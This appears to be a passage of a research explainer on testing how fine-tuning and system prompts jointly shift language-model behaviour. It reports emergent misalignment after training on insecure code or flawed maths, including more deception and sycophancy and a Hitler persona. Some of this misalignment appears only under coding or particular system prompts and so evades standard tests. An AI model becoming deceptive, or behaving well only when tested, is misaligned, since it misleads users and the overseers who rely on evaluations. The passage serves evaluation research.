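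Some models changed much more than others. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its Δ may reflect reduced competence. Qwen's Δ may be so low because the training method left parts of its unusual architecture untouched. The researchers trained each combination only once, so the rankings could change with another run.

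### The same headline rate with different profiles

Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on flawed maths solutions each gave a rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions. But EMERGE found a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination after the insecure code and 0.31 for deception after the flawed maths. A tester who used only Betley's questions would have concluded that neither dataset did any harm.

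Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference in each pair had a median of 0.28, about four times what resampling the test items would produce. These pairs make up about a quarter of all possible pairs, so many of the fine-tunes probably had rates at or near zero. Eight questions may therefore be too few to detect some of the differences.

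An average over the eight behaviours can also hide differences between models. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B had similar average shifts (0.236 and 0.217). But Qwen became noticeably more sycophantic (0.223) while Gemma hardly did (0.005), and Gemma's shift in deception was larger.

The headline rate is still useful as a measure of overall damage. Its rank correlation with the average Δ was 0.84, and a single common factor explained 77.5% of the variation between profiles after the researchers removed average differences between datasets. Most harmful behaviours rise together, but deception and help with weapons are the main exceptions. The judges' scores are also uncertain, because their agreement with a human annotator was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

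### Distance from the training data

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model, and this persona then affects answers on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the misalignment is ordinary generalisation and is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data.

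The researchers took 822 real requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's activations for each request and for the training examples. They then measured the cosine distance between each request's activations and the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning the model, they had GPT-5.4 score its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

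Answers were more harmful when requests were closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The researchers calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the layer with the strongest result. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it is for single requests, although the relationship held across many layers.

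The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting advice as code, with the same content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This fits the theory, because the standard test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

Li and colleagues also compared four fine-tunes with the original models, which were given a system prompt telling them to be evil. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 for the fine-tunes but only −0.08 for the prompted models. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not just switch a model to an evil persona. The result counts against a persona that is equally active on all prompts, though there could still be one that some prompts bring out more than others. Distance predicts where harmful answers will appear, while the persona theory is meant to explain why training on bad code or bad advice leads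 to so many other kinds of harm.

Distance barely predicts the effect of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions made the evilness scores vary widely, but their correlations with distance were only −0.06 to −0.12. A predictor fitted to the models' earlier harmful answers did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

### Changes that appear only under certain system prompts

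If harmful behaviour is strongest near the training data, a system prompt that resembles those data could bring it out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by mixing insecure code with harmless chat examples. They asked the resulting fine-tunes Betley's eight questions, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

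| Model | Insecure code in training data | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The coding prompt contains no harmful request, and the questions are unrelated to code. A tester who used no system prompt would have judged these fine-tunes almost harmless.

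Further training on good examples removes most of the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model that had been trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples and still found misalignment under the coding prompt, but only in 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers.

Inoculation prompting is another remedy with a similar weakness. During training, developers add a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with that prompt instead of adopting it in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code this way, then tested it under other system prompts. It gave misaligned answers even when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

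Misalignment was especially common under a prompt that closely matched two of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, one about offending people and one about reflecting a post's tone. The same prompt did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a fine-tune on secure code, so the effect of such instructions can depend heavily on a model's training. This doesn't show that Grok had any comparable training.

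The "helpful assistant" line usually seems to leave this kind of misalignment hidden. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested models that had been trained on insecure code under the same "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. These models showed no emergent misalignment with an empty system prompt or with "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant." They showed it when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told "You write insecure code". "You write secure code" also brought it out, so mentioning the training task can matter more than whether the prompt asks for good or bad behavior.

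Asking a model to be helpful and harmless can also increase misalignment, though. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, 6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The instruction "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless, significantly increased that rate, probably because it shares the words "adopt" and "character" with the inoculation prompt. Other prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt also brought out the Hitler persona.

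Testing a fine-tuned model only under the ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt is a poor choice, because the model may behave well under that prompt and badly under a customer's own instructions. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the ordinary prompt for a main test of 200 requests, then repeats 50 of them under other system prompts.

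## How to test prompt effects and training effects together

Most of the experiments so far varied either the system prompt or the training. A company that releases a fine-tune with a new system prompt changes both at once, and the effect of one can depend on the other. For example, a coding prompt brought out misalignment in fine-tunes that seemed almost harmless without it. Researchers can measure how the two interact with a crossed design, which tests every version of the model under every system prompt.

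### The steps in order

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the questions, settings and measure in advance | Reporting whichever result happened to change |
| 2. Test each model version under each system prompt | Crediting the training with an effect of the prompt, or the reverse |
| 3. Write several wordings of each prompt | A result that depends on one phrase |
| 4. Draw repeated answers | Mistaking chance for an effect |
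| 5. Hide the condition from the scorer | A scorer finding what they expect |
| 6. Analyse by question | Treating many answers to a few questions as broad evidence |

Fixing the measure includes fixing its direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, kept the question, model, settings and answer format the same and changed only the prompt. Their models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One measure was the share of sentence pairs that received different labels under different prompts. This can be high even if the changes have no common direction. Another measured movement towards a particular label:

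shift = P(label | prompt stressing that label) − P(label | neutral prompt)

Aimless changes tend to cancel out in this measure, so it is a better test of whether a prompt had its intended effect.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know how often two versions of a model agree with a statement, with and without the "helpful assistant" line:

| | No system prompt | "Helpful assistant" | Prompt effect |
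|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Fine-tune | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Training effect | 10 points | 23 points | 13 points |

The prompt raises agreement by 2 points in the earlier version and by 15 points in the fine-tuned version. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 13 points. Subtracting the effect of training without the prompt from the effect of training with the prompt gives the same figure.

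A developer who compared only the earlier version without the prompt and the fine-tuned version with it would see a rise of 25 points. The full table shows that 10 of those points come from the training alone, 2 come from the prompt alone, and 13 appear only when the two are combined.

With n independent answers in each of the four cells, the interaction's 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(Σ p(1 − p) / n)

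where p is the share of agreement in each cell. The margin is largest when every p is 50%, so it is at most about 10 points with 400 answers per cell and about 20 with 100. For the percentages in the example, the margins are 8.8 and 17.7 points. With 400 answers, the interaction is probably between 4 and 22 points. With 100, the range is −5 to 31, so there might be no interaction at all.

Percentages can also distort an interaction near 0% or 100%. If the fine-tune had started at 95%, the prompt could have added at most 5 points. Checking the odds (the chance of agreement divided by the chance of disagreement) helps guard against this. In the example, the prompt multiplies the odds by 1.09 in the earlier version and by 2.43 in the fine-tune, so the interaction appears in both percentages and odds.

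### Repeated answers and independent questions

If the developer cares about only one statement, 400 separate answers to it are independent draws, and the margins above are correct. But the result applies only to that statement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate text, likewise states that agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions about only the prompt and model that produced them.

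A developer usually wants to know about a whole class of statements. Suppose the 400 answers in each cell are 20 answers to each of 20 statements. If the model always gave the same answer to a statement under the same condition, the 400 answers would contain no more information than 20, and the margin could be as large as 44 points.

To avoid false precision, the developer should calculate the interaction separately for each statement, then see how much it varies from one statement to another. The margin for the average is roughly

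1.96 · √[(s² + w²/m) / Q]

where Q is the number of statements and m is the number of answers to each one in each cell. The true interaction varies between statements with a standard deviation of s, and w is the standard deviation due to chance when m is 1. If s is 30 points and w is 80, the margins are:

| Statements | Answers to each, per cell | Total per cell | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 15 points |
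| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 13 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 12 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 8 points |

Doubling the number of statements from 20 to 40, without increasing the total number of answers, helps more than collecting ten times as many answers to the same 20. Repeated answers are still useful for measuring how much of the variation is due to chance, but two or three per statement may be enough.

Two models fine-tuned on identical data can differ by chance. A single training run therefore shows only what happened in that run, and testing a claim about the data's effect requires several runs.

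### Why one wording is not enough

The size of an effect can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much a model's answers shift when a prompt confidently asserts something. The shift was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points with three wordings. The average was 30.4, with an interval of 20.7 to 42.0 when the researchers resampled both the questions and the wordings. They warn that three wordings are too few to draw conclusions about untested ones.

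Repeating one wording cannot reveal this problem. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models choose genes from the results of an experiment. Two similar prompts each gave very stable choices when repeated, but the two prompts led to different choices. The opposite mistake is to take one answer per wording and attribute every difference to the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that this can exaggerate prompt effects. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the two sources of variation by asking each attitude question ten times with one wording, then with 30 wordings at a temperature of 0.

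The wordings must also set the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to share the same content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. An empty system prompt can't be reworded, so the researcher should reword the user's message as well.

### How scoring can exaggerate the effect of wording

Researchers call changes of this kind prompt sensitivity. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. Across 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points.

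*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A common method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without letting it write an answer. Other methods look for an exact string, so they may reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they scored probabilities, but 0.5 points when another model judged its written answers.

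On maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results, so a model judge is not essential. The scoring method should accept every correct form of an answer.

Average scores can still stay stable when individual answers change, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, but this was true of only 52% on GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions.

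Using a model to score answers can also exaggerate sensitivity to wording. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which made 132,000 prompts with the originals. One of Alibaba's Qwen models answered every prompt once, and Grok scored the answers from 1 to 100. The standard deviation across wordings ranged from about 9 points for health questions to 14 for logic puzzles.

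These figures probably overestimate sensitivity to wording. Each prompt got only one answer, so the figures include random variation between answers. Some variants also added irrelevant stories, vagueness or typing errors. Grok scored all 11 answers together and was instructed to use the whole scale and give different scores to answers that differed even subtly.

Xie and colleagues also found that instructions with higher average scores had more stable scores, and called this a scaling law. Part of that relationship is unavoidable on a scale that stops at 100, because scores that average 98 can't vary widely.

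Xie and colleagues gave the scorer, Grok, the original instruction and numbered answers, without telling it which variant of the wording had produced each answer. In a crossed design, the researcher should likewise mix the answers from all four cells and remove the model's name and the system prompt. Some answers will still reveal their condition, for example by mentioning a role.

The researcher should also report refusals and unreadable answers for each cell, because dropping them could leave the cells with different sets of questions. If each question has a right response, d′ and c can show whether a change reflects better judgement or just a greater readiness to give one response.

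### How large wording effects are on current models

Scoring can't explain every effect of wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked for answers of an exact length and counted the words with a program. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, complied 49.5% of the time when told to answer "using exactly N words", but only 28.9% of the time when told to avoid any other number of words. A positive instruction with the number at the end of the sentence also lowered compliance substantially, so negative phrasing was not the whole cause.

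An instruction's wording can change which model seems best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the original instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N".

For questions with one right answer, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy fell from the original version to the worst of several altered ones, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) compared three prompts on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One had no system prompt, one cast the model as an expert instructor, and one allowed only a letter as the answer. For an open-ended task, *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored the creature's novelty.

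| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test | GPT-5 | Three different prompts | 0.2 points |
| Six multiple-choice tests | Claude Opus 4.5 | Paraphrases | 0.4-point loss |
| Six multiple-choice tests | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Paraphrases | 5.7-point loss |
| Six multiple-choice tests | Claude Opus 4.5 | Word-level noise, such as typos | 6.5-point loss |
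| Six multiple-choice tests | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Word-level noise, such as typos | 9.3-point loss |
| Exact word count | Eleven models | "Avoid" instead of "using exactly" | 20.5-point loss |
| Alien creature | GPT-6 Astra | Six wordings | Average score from 2.13 to 5.07 |

On questions with a right answer, sensible rewording changed these models' accuracy by between almost nothing and six points. The effects were much larger for awkwardly worded rules and for creative work. Some of the range in GPT-6 Astra's scores is probably due to chance, since it wrote only ten answers to each new wording. It scored highest on the wording in which the creature had "evolved", which may have changed the task slightly.

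GPT-5 may have been steady on the law test partly because it reasons before each answer, but it also scored nearly 99%, which left little room for change. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions with word-level noise, it still lost an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without step-by-step reasoning. The newest models may be steadier than the ones in the table, but a developer can't assume so for a new task.

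### Choosing a null comparison

A null comparison is the value a measure would take if the claimed effect were absent. For an interaction this value is zero, but some measures are large even without an effect. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. They subtracted the share of problems a model solved under every wording from the share it solved under at least one. The average gap was 74.7 percentage points.

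A model with a 90% chance of solving any problem, whatever the wording, would have an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of solving the same problem 21 times in a row and would almost certainly solve it at least once. The gap between those two chances would be 89 points, even though the model isn't sensitive to wording.

Thakur and colleagues used a temperature of 0 to remove random variation between runs, but a trivial edit to the text can still change a model's answer when its top answers are almost equally likely. A better null comparison would sample 21 answers to the original wording at an ordinary temperature, then measure how much larger the gap is with 21 different wordings.

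The right comparison depends on the claim:

- To show that a wording matters, researchers can run the original wording again. Zhan and colleagues did this and got 49.5% and 49.2%, so a drop of 20 points was clearly not chance.
- To show that a particular role matters, they need a neutral line of similar length as well as an empty prompt, after checking that the chat template adds no hidden default.
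- To show that the content of the training data matters, they can fine-tune the same model on harmless examples in the same format.
- To show that models vary less than people, they need people's answers to the same questions, which the original study of similarity between models lacked.

A statistically non-significant difference is not enough to show that a prompt has no effect. In the invented example, the earlier version's prompt effect of 2 points has a margin of error of nearly 7 points with 400 answers per cell, so the true effect could be as high as 9. Ku used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a limit chosen in advance, which was 2 points. GPT-5 passed in all nine comparisons. Two small models passed in none, although their scores did not differ significantly between prompts either, so the data could not show whether the prompt affected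 them.

### Comparing a base model with a chat model

A base model has no chat format, so comparing it with a chat model that uses a template changes both the training and the format. *Mind the Gap* used a fairer test for stories, giving both models plain text and then testing the chat model again with its template.

The plain text must still make the task clear. Researchers often put worked examples before the question, so that an answer is the most natural continuation. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) used five examples when testing large base models. Both models should receive the same examples. Examples can influence the opinions a model expresses and make its answers less varied, so for stories it may be better to give both models the same opening sentence instead.

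A researcher can also write a role as plain text, such as "The following is a conversation with a helpful assistant." A base model processes this as part of a document, while a chat model has been trained to follow system prompts, so the role's effects on the two models are not strictly comparable.

Another approach is to compare the probabilities of the answer options, which does not require the base model to write a usable reply. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, used this method to compare PaLM, a Google model from 2022, with people's answers to the World Values Survey. In simplified form, the probability of option a, averaged over K wordings of the question, is

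P(a) = (1/K) Σ [pₖ(a) / Σ pₖ(option)]

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to an option under wording k, and the inner sum covers all the options. Averaging reduces the influence of any one wording.

But this kind of scoring made Gemma 2 look so unstable. An option's probability depends on its phrasing, and long options tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* deals with this by paraphrasing each option and using the version the model finds most probable. Reporting how much probability falls outside the listed options is also useful, because if most of it does, the model would usually give an answer that isn't listed.

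Using one format for both models can also be unfair. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another. When they changed formats, the ranking of Llama 2 13B and 70B reversed by at least two points about 14% of the time. The researcher should therefore test several formats and report each model's range of scores.

### Test prompts and deployed prompts

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies and other vendors, and those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. The lengths varied so much that a few huge prompts probably raised the average, but a typical one is still likely to be far longer than most test prompts, such as the five-word "You are a helpful assistant".

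Deployed prompts also differ in content. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to instructions for tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, 5% to safety and only 3% to the assistant's identity. Many prompts contained instructions that might conflict. For example, 286 of the 407 contained requests for both brevity and thoroughness, though these may apply to different situations.

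Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, and Patsakis and colleagues could not verify them. Only 31 were official, all from Anthropic. For five Claude models, the researchers compared the published prompt with a leaked one. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, 34.5% about safety, while the leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, 8.9% about safety. These safety percentages are rough because the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a small check. In four of the five pairs, at least 76% of the published prompt's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked version, which suggests that those leaks are at least partly genuine.

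Patsakis and colleagues did not test how these prompts affect answers. A role line might have less influence among thousands of words about tools, or it might conflict with some of that text. Testing a one-line prompt can therefore show that the line can change a model's answers, but not how much it would change them in a product. A developer could measure that by running both versions of the model on the complete deployed prompt, including its tools, with and without the line.
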